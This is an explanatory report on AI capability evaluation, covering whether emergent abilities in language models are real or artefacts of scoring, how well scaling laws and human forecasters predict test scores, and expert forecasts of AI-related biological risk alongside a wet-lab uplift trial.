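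Replacing a saturated test takes time. METR added its warning about 16-hour tasks in May 2026 and published the longer tasks more than six months later, in November. If horizons were doubling every four months, they tripled in that time. Longer tasks are also expensive to prepare. Timing three experts on each of thirty 100-hour tasks would take 9,000 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. Testers can save money by estimating the times instead, as METR did for 26 of its 31 long tasks, but this makes the measurement least certain for the most capable models.

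## Are sudden jumps real or made by the scoring?

A test that is too hard for early models can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether this explains the jumps seen in language models or whether some abilities really do appear all at once. The answer affects how much warning anyone can expect, because a better test can detect an emerging ability early only if it grows gradually.

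### The curves that started the dispute

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects examples of abilities that emerge abruptly and argues that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" compiled results for eight tasks from five families of models: GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. Models in a family share a design and differ mainly in size. Four of the tasks came from BIG-Bench: arithmetic, transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet, unscrambling letters and answering questions in Persian. The others included MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, and Word in Context, a test of word meaning in particular sentences. On each task, scores stayed close to chance as the models grew and then rose well above it. In arithmetic, the jump came at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3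 and 68 billion for LaMDA.

The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on the Word in Context test when given one example, and its developers suspected that its basic design was to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same kind of design and 540 billion parameters, so failure at one size was poor evidence about what a larger model would do.

The model size at which an ability appears varies. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than random guessing, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be part of the reason. A developer may therefore be able to produce a new ability by improving the data, without building a larger model.

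Wei and colleagues also saw that the scoring might cause some of the jumps. If a long answer counts only when every character is right, a model can improve a lot before its score rises. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers.

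### One wrong token spoils the answer

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this doubt into a mathematical model. Suppose an answer has *k* tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

accuracy = *p*ᵏ

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

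| Chance that each token is right | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong tokens | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Answers with no mistakes | 0.1% | 4% | 21% | 74% |

Both lower rows describe the same answers. Someone who counts wrong tokens sees steady improvement, while someone who counts perfect answers sees almost none and then a rapid rise.

Scaling laws describe how loss falls as models grow, and accuracy can be calculated from loss. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, so *p* = exp(−loss), and the accuracy on an answer of *k* tokens is exp(−*k* × loss). Suppose the loss halves each time the number of parameters grows tenfold. If *p* starts at 0.80 and the answer is 30 tokens long, five models, each ten times larger than the last, would score about 0.1, 4, 19, 43 and 66 per cent. The score climbs steeply across the five models, but a developer who had trained only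 the first and fourth would see it go straight from 0.1 to 43 per cent.

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that answers 0.1 per cent of questions correctly will usually get none right on a test of 100 questions, so testers may conclude that it can't do the task at all. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about 10 right.

Multiple-choice tests can also produce a jump. If a model gives the right option a probability of 33 per cent and a wrong one 35 per cent, it scores zero on that question. If the next model reverses those figures, it gets full marks, though the probabilities have hardly changed. When the right and wrong options are this close on many questions, a small improvement can raise the score a lot.

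### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and pictures

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only perfect answers counted, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

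For other model families, the researchers had only published results. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods showed possible jumps. In a list of jumps that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92 per cent involved two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The researchers then rescored tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice scoring. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities that a model gives to the options.

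In their last test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One set of small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the reconstructions whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count jumped. They got a similar result by giving a network credit only when it classified several handwritten characters in a row correctly.

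Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. He and his colleagues make a weaker claim in their paper, where they write that some reported jumps appear to be mirages and that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Objections to the reply

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, question whether the smoother score measures arithmetic at all. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Berti and colleagues also point out that some of the smooth curves use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10 to nearly 100 per cent looks modest.

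They also object to the cutoff for BIG-Bench. By their account, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a jump only when the gap between a model family's best and worst scores was more than 100 times the typical step from one model to the next. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would have a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. A lower cutoff would have counted more jumps, but it would not explain why so many of the jumps on Wei's own list involve the same two scoring rules.

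A few jumps remained when the scoring gave partial credit. Berti and colleagues list French translation, a task about chemical elements, transcription from the phonetic alphabet and a form of arithmetic. The translation result is weak evidence of a real jump because it relied on BLEU, a score based on matching runs of words. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU changes sharply when a model makes slightly fewer mistakes.

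*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, recommends checking any claimed jump by using another score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for a mechanism inside the network. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Lu and others in which models showed no emergent (abrupt) abilities on 20 of 22 tasks unless the prompt contained worked examples. Many separate jumps might therefore come from one underlying ability, learning from examples in the prompt. The models tested are old, and newer ones do far better.

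### When a nearly right answer is useless

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the scoring, some tasks fail unless every part is correct, and for those it makes sense to count only perfect answers. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the right person. If one wrong step ruins a 30-step chemical procedure, a model with a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right will fail about 96 times in 100.

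*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on a Korean benchmark. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations, then rose suddenly. In one group of questions, the last step is a simple division, which the researchers did not consider an emergent ability. They suggested that errors had built up over the earlier steps. If so, the models had been improving before the scores rose, but people who needed the final answer gained almost nothing until then.

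The threshold also depends on the user. An expert who can spot and repair three bad steps might get useful help from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time on each step, while a novice might need 99 per cent. It also depends on how many attempts the user can make. A model that produces a perfect answer 0.12 per cent of the time has about a 71 per cent chance of producing at least one in 1,000 independent attempts. An attacker who can check attempts automatically, as with many software exploits, could use such a model long before it scored well on a test. The same success rate would be of little use to someone whose attempts each took weeks in a laboratory.

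For long tasks, the formula *p*ᵏ can also be too high or too low. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent. One mistake can lead to others, and an agent may notice a mistake and correct it.

### Abilities that start below a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps by comparing models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or large and trained on less.

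On eight tasks, such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, scores rose steadily from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), every model scored near chance until its loss reached about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. At a loss of 2.2, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token is about one in nine.

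Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exams using the probability that a model gave to the correct option. This continuous measure also began to improve only below the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, gave a less clear result because it improved above the threshold as well. Du and colleagues warn that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance. For example, a model that guesses among four options with complete certainty has an average score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25 per cent has a score of 0.75. The second model is no better at picking the correct option, only less overconfident. The same effect could account for some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA.

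The experiment is good evidence that progress can start abruptly, but the scores rose gradually after that. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer, so another developer could not use it as a warning threshold. Loss also does not always predict ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and others on two models that predicted text equally well but performed very differently on other tasks when the data differed from their training data.

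### The same training with different luck

A random seed sets a network's starting numbers and often the order of its training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same design, size and data. Developers usually train one large model of each size, so they seldom learn what another seed would have produced.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models with hundreds of random seeds. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

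An invented example shows how this can create a jump. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five successive model sizes, and a model scores 90 if it learns the skill and 0 if it does not. Averaged over many seeds, the score rises in even steps from 9 to 81. A developer who trains one model of each size has about a 57 per cent chance of seeing a run of zeros followed by a run of 90s. The jump is real for those models, but the size at which it appears depends partly on luck. In most other cases, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

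The split between success and failure also began suddenly. No single-layer model could add the longer numbers, however wide it was, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. Zhao and colleagues regard this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most seeds succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a curve based on one seed could badly overestimate how large a model had to be.

They then looked for the same effect in language models. Training many from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights in two parts of each network with random numbers. They trained these models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When 5 per cent of the data was MMLU, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the smaller models split into two groups, one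 scoring near zero and the other at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The larger models all scored around or above the guessing level on the same 10 per cent mixture.

The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of right and wrong answers, and a statistical test gave a probability below 0.001 that a single group would look so divided. This is strong evidence against the claim that a continuous score removes every jump. But the two groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which the original Qwen models could already do before the researchers damaged them. The experiment therefore shows that learning a format can be all or nothing, but not that learning a dangerous skill can be.

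Results from large populations of models look smoother. Berti and colleagues summarise work by Sun and Wang, who analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones and found no sharp jump on any of the twelve. This is compatible with Zhao's findings, because jumps in individual models can disappear in an average. The models also came from different developers and were trained differently, which would make any shared threshold harder to see.

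### What changes inside the network

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, investigated what happens at the moment of a jump. They used Pythia, a public set of language models with copies saved throughout training. They studied five model sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and ten seeds of each.

In one task, the model sees a sequence, then most of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next item. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though models of the same size learned it at very different points in training. In each model that learned the task, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply from one saved copy to the next.

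The jump coincided with a change in the network's attention heads, which control how much the calculation for each token draws on earlier tokens. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one head focused on the previous token and another on the item to copy, and the model could not solve the task without both.

The researchers then took the saved copy from just before the jump and gave 16 of its attention heads the patterns they would have just after it. This restored most of the missing performance, which is better evidence that the patterns caused the jump than the timing alone. Three other tasks gave similar results, including one that involved identifying who in a sentence was receiving something. On an artificial task with a known correct pattern, steering the heads towards that pattern made the model learn smoothly and almost immediately,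 instead of going long periods without progress.

These jumps occur during training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. The two are related, since a smaller model may finish training before it learns a pattern that a larger one picks up early. The saved copies were also up to 1,000 training steps apart, so a climb lasting several hundred steps would look instantaneous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports an abrupt change in the words that a model with 3.6 million parameters produced, with no visible sign of it in the loss curve. The study used a single tiny model trained on Shakespeare, so it adds little evidence.

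### How far this applies to the strongest models

GPT-3 has about 430 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues studied, and more than 100 times as many as the larger Qwen model. Nobody is likely to repeat the seed experiments on frontier models, because training with 80 seeds would cost $40 billion at the $500 million per run that Bengio and colleagues give for the largest training runs.

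The small experiments give some reason to expect luck to matter less in larger models, because larger models succeeded more often on almost every task. A company training a very large model can expect it to learn copying. But a large model is also given much harder tasks, and a reasonable guess is that some of those may lie close to the limit of what it can learn, where luck would matter again. The experiments also involved predicting text, so they do not show whether reinforcement learning, which now drives much of the progress, produces similar splits.

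There is evidence from a larger model that some jumps do not depend on the scoring. Du and colleagues found their loss threshold in models of up to 32 billion parameters, although they did not test whether the results varied with the random seed.

### Which jumps matter for a warning

The jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic and many of those in BIG-Bench disappear, or become much gentler, under a score that gives partial credit. An evaluator who uses such a score from the start can see early that the ability is developing. In the 30-token example, the number of wrong tokens halves between the first model and the second, while the share of perfect answers rises only to 4 per cent. This early sign is useful only if someone chooses the right score in advance and acts on the sign before the model crosses the practical threshold.

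The delayed start on MMLU and the split between seeds remain under continuous scores. They matter more for warning than jumps made by the scoring, because changing the score does not reveal them earlier. They also make it risky to apply one model's test results to another. Suppose a dangerous skill appears in 30 per cent of training runs at a certain size. A developer that trains one model and tests it properly will probably find nothing. If it then trains three more with the same design, size and data, there is about a 66 per cent chance that at least one will have the skill. The first model's clean result would be good evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about the next one.

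## Can capabilities be forecast in advance?

Developers can forecast a new model's loss quite accurately before they train it, but they are much worse at forecasting its score on a particular test. Forecasting what people will be able to do with the model, or how much harm will follow, is harder still. An accurate forecast of one of these may be of little help in forecasting the next. For example, experts expected AI to take more than five years to match top virologists on a test, but it did so within months. Other experts overestimated how much AI would help novices with practical laboratory work.

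### The scaling law for loss

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in 2022, after training more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. It predicts a model's loss *L* from its number of parameters, *N*, and the number of tokens in its training text, *D*:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵃ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵇ

Here *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can always predict the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Both shrink as the developer adds more, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* as 1.69, *A* as 406.4, *B* as 410.7, *a* as 0.34 and *b* as 0.28. For three models, these numbers give:

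| Parameters | Tokens of text | *E* | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.69 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.69 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.69 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 |

Each model has ten times the parameters and ten times the text of the one before, which takes about 100 times as much computing power. The first step lowers the loss by 0.45 and the second by only 0.22. The formula also helps a developer decide how to divide its computing budget between a larger model and more text. If the developer kept enlarging the first model without adding text, the loss would never fall below 1.69 + 0.54 = 2.23, which is higher than the second model's loss.

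In practice, a developer trains many small models, finds the constants that best fit their losses, and uses them to predict the loss of a model too expensive to train more than once. The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the 2022 data in 2024 and got quite different values for some of them, but the new values change the third model's predicted loss only from 1.91 to about 1.96.

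### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company predicted the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and the prediction was very close.

OpenAI also forecast one skill, solving the short programming problems in HumanEval, which a computer can check. It predicted GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems, grouped the rest by difficulty, and forecast the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes smoothly even when success is rare. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

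Another task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a decision by what the person knew at the time. Suppose someone accepts a bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing £100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning £10. Accepting is a mistake even if they happen to win. Earlier models had done worse on such questions as they got larger, but GPT-4 got almost all of them right. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

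The programming forecast is the more encouraging result for preparedness, but OpenAI chose a skill with an existing test and a suitable way to score it.

### From loss to a test score

Most forecasts of test scores take two steps. The developer first predicts the new model's loss from the computing power used to train it, then predicts its score from the loss. For the second step, the developer fits a curve, often S-shaped like those in the capability indexes, to the losses and scores of small models. This step is the weaker one because very different curves can fit the small models equally well.

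Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options per question, so that guessing scores 25 per cent, and that scores follow this curve:

score = 25 + 75 ÷ (1 + exp(20(*L* − *M*)))

*M* is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. If *M* is 1.95, the three models in the table above score 25, 27 and 77 per cent. If *M* is 1.80, they score 25, 25 and 32 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, luck typically moves a score by about four points, so a developer who had trained only the first two models could not tell which value of *M* was right. The developer could predict the third model's loss almost exactly, but not whether it would score 32 or 77 per cent.

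That example assumes that every task follows some S-shaped curve, and many do not. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to predict them on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores jumped, fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, or followed no trend.

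The forecast also depends on which text the developer uses to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, by testing how well they chose the most plausible continuation of a passage. When loss was measured on C4, models with the same loss did equally well whichever collection they had trained on. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for a given loss. On a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better.

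Small differences in how researchers run a test can also change the trends they find. Two research groups used ten of the same tasks, and three of those showed clearly different trends. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. In another case, one group's models were too similar in loss to show a trend, but a trend appeared across the other group's wider range.

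The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of tasks and fairly small models, so it is not an estimate for today's strongest models. Lourie and colleagues also think better methods may solve some of these problems.

A flat trend can also mislead. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested older models on 250 mathematics questions from the MMLU exam. The largest model had 240 times as many parameters as the smallest and a loss 31 per cent lower, but every model scored about 20 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The experiment was small, but someone who extrapolated from those models would have expected little from larger ones, whereas GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on the full exam.

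### Two newer methods

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed curve with a small neural network that learns to forecast from past training runs. The network receives a model's test scores from the first fifth of its training and predicts the scores for the rest. It also receives the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 individual words, because the average loss leaves out useful detail. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is moderately unsure about every word and the other predicts some words very well and others very badly.

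Hu and colleagues trained this network on 144 runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters, then tested it on models with up to 12 billion, including some with unfamiliar designs and training data. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave the curves each model's true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with its 80 per cent ranges containing the true score 78 per cent of the time.

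An error of two points is less impressive than it sounds because many of the scores did not change much. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from past runs gave an error of 3.9 points, and the network reduced this to 2.0. The method also needs the first fifth of a run before it can predict anything. In a 100-day run, it would give at most 80 days of warning before training ended, and only for abilities that somebody was already testing.

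Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results from thousands of models with openly available parameters. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that 98 per cent of models would not exceed, even after post-training by their developers. They fitted this limit to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

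On four of the six benchmarks, between 96 and 100 per cent of later models stayed below the limit, but on difficult mathematics problems, later models kept exceeding it. A forecast based on pretraining compute missed much of that improvement, as one would expect from Millidge's argument about targeted training.

The test was also easier than forecasting the next generation of leading models, because Zhang and colleagues checked their limits only at amounts of computing power they had already seen. Using one fixed limit for each benchmark, regardless of computing power, gave an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for their method. Both new methods are improvements, but neither has predicted a new skill in a model much larger than any before it.

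### Can gains from reinforcement learning be extrapolated?

Reinforcement learning has no scaling law as well established as the one for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 hours of time on graphics processors comparing ways to train models, and found that the success rate often followed an S-shaped curve:

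*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*H* ÷ *C*)ᵏ)

*R*₀ is the success rate before this training, *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest rate the method can reach, and *C* is the computing power used so far. *H* is the computing power that gives half the possible gain, and *k* sets the steepness of the curve.

Suppose two methods both start at 20 per cent and *k* is 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 per cent and achieves half of its gain in 4,000 hours. The second has a ceiling of 60 per cent and takes 10,000 hours to achieve half of its gain. After 4,000 hours, the first method leads by 35 per cent to 31. After 40,000 hours, it trails by 47 per cent to 52. A developer who compared the methods early would choose the wrong one, unless they fitted the curves and estimated the ceilings.

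In their largest experiment with ScaleRL, their best method, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and accurately predicted the success rate over the next 50,000. This suggests that a developer can forecast the results of a targeted training programme once enough of the run is complete to show where the curve is levelling off. The developer would learn little about side effects from such a forecast, because the main test used new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

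### The record of human forecasters

Governments seldom see developers' training runs, so they depend more on expert judgment. In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks for June 2022. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44 per cent to 57, but it reached 68. On MATH, a set of problems from American school competitions, they expected about 13 per cent and thought anything above 20 extremely unlikely, but the result was 50. Steinhardt himself had predicted an even lower score on MATH than they did.

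Some forecasters learned from this. In mid-2022, Steinhardt made new predictions for July 2023, assigning probabilities to a range of possible scores. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both forecasts were good. But later in 2022, superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still underestimated progress on benchmarks. The typical superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical expert in 2030, but AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

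The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts for forecasts about AI. Many of its questions concern 2030 or later, so nobody can yet compare those forecasts with outcomes.

Forecasters have also expected too much. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, machine learning experts were reasonably accurate overall, but they overestimated progress in robotics and games and underestimated it in language and programming. In her 2022 survey, experts expected it to be years before AI could write a good school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months.

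Some forecasts of spending were too low and others too high. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. The blog Planned Obsolescence called this far too low and predicted that a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Bengio and colleagues later estimated that the largest runs cost about $500 million, already several times the tournament's forecast for 2030 but half the blog's forecast for 2025.

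AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a more recent example of expecting too much. It describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman within a few years. When its authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as the scenario described, although most of the predictions without numbers were on track. Even so, someone who planned around AI 2027 would have been closer on timing than someone who trusted the 2021 MATH forecasts.

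Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. They are probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event would be if another happened. Preparedness depends heavily on such questions, because a government wants to know how much a new AI capability would raise the risk of an attack.

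### When would AI match expert virologists?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked conditional questions of this kind in its largest study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts included staff of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

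One of the researchers' questions was when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Such troubleshooting matters because an amateur who follows a published procedure will often fail and not know why. The median answer was after 2030.

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, TIME reports. Most experts thought the capabilities they were asked about were likely to arrive between 2030 and 2040. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could match the top team. A government that had relied on the median forecast would have planned for at least five years of lead time but had only about two months. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also reached another capability in the survey, giving good answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

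The forecasters misjudged what AI systems could already do, as well as what they would be able to do later. Seth Donoughe, a co-author who works at SecureBio, a non-profit that tries to prevent pandemics, was already testing AI systems on virology troubleshooting, but the forecasters did not know this. Showing them recent results from the same test might have improved their forecasts more than any new forecasting method.

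The researchers also asked about the annual risk, in 2028, of an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. The experts gave their estimates first with no assumptions about AI and then under various assumptions. These are some of their median answers:

| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
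| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

An annual risk of 0.3 per cent means one such epidemic about every 330 years on average, while 1.5 per cent means one about every 67 years. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The last row covers two kinds of safeguard. AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and would not release the parameters of their strongest models. Companies that make DNA and RNA to order would have to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The experts thought these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The fall to 0.4 per cent is measured from the influenza scenario, so it does not show how much the safeguards would reduce the 1.5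 per cent in the second row.

The forecasts in the second and third rows are hard to reconcile. If half of all non-experts could make a live influenza virus with AI, they would be much closer to causing an epidemic than if AI had merely done well on a test. Yet the experts assigned a slightly lower risk to the virus scenario. The difference could be chance, since these are medians from a small group, but it suggests the experts did not have a precise idea of how test results lead to harm.

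### High test scores and little help in the laboratory

Soon after o3 matched the virologists, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial to test whether AI could help novices with practical work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks and all the materials they needed to attempt several tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus often used in research. Active Site randomly chose which novices could use several language models from the summer of 2025 in addition to the internet, and it had the biosecurity safeguards removed from some of those models.

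The forecasts were too high this time, as Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report. They asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three main tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
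| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, even though they knew the laboratory work best. They may have forgotten how difficult the tasks are for a beginner, but the groups were small, so the differences between them could be partly chance.

Only about nine people completed all three tasks, so the trial could not detect a small effect. A rough calculation gives a 95 per cent range from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. That rules out the 15-point advantage that the median forecasts implied, but not an advantage of a few points. The result applies only to models from mid-2025, to novices and to these three tasks. An experienced biologist might have got more out of the same models.

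The two biology studies show why a benchmark score and a usable capability need separate forecasts. Even with an expert-level AI system, a novice might not notice a detail that the system needs, or might understand its advice but lack the manual skill to follow it. In areas such as software, where an agent can do the work itself, the gap between a test score and a usable capability should be smaller.

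After learning the result, forecasters expected 7 per cent of an AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent with 2030 models. Before the trial, they had expected a higher success rate with 2025 models than they now expected with 2030 models. They may be right that laboratory skill improves slowly, but they may also have overreacted to one small trial. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

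### Forecasting real-world harm

A forecast that a large epidemic has a 0.3 per cent chance of happening each year is hard to check. If the forecast is right, the chance of no such epidemic in ten years is 97 per cent, but if the true annual risk is five times as high, at 1.5 per cent, the chance is still 86 per cent. Ten years without a large epidemic would therefore give a government very little evidence about which figure to believe.

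Forecasters also disagree widely. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median risk of a large outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median of 0.18 per cent. This is weak evidence that the true risk is lower, because people who predicted the trial well may not be good at predicting outbreaks.

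The median of 0.3 per cent is also surprising because experts in the earlier study had said that a result like o3's on the virology test would raise the annual risk to 1.5 per cent. Parry and colleagues did their survey after August 2025, when o3's result was already public. They surveyed different people and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Even so, forecasters do not seem to have raised their estimates fivefold once the condition was met. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to ask its original experts again, which would be a better test.

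A conditional forecast does not isolate cause and effect, as Astral Codex Ten cautions about the method in general. In early 2025, the experts thought that an AI system matching top virologists by 2026 would be a sign of very fast progress. They may have raised their risk estimates partly because they imagined a world where AI had many other powerful abilities. A government that attributes the increase to this one ability could overestimate the danger.

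When forecasters learned how little AI had helped novices, they changed their estimates of outbreak risk less than their views of laboratory skill. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If a repeated trial found that 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of the other group, they would put the annual risk at 0.7 per cent. In their view, a fivefold increase in novices' success would therefore roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

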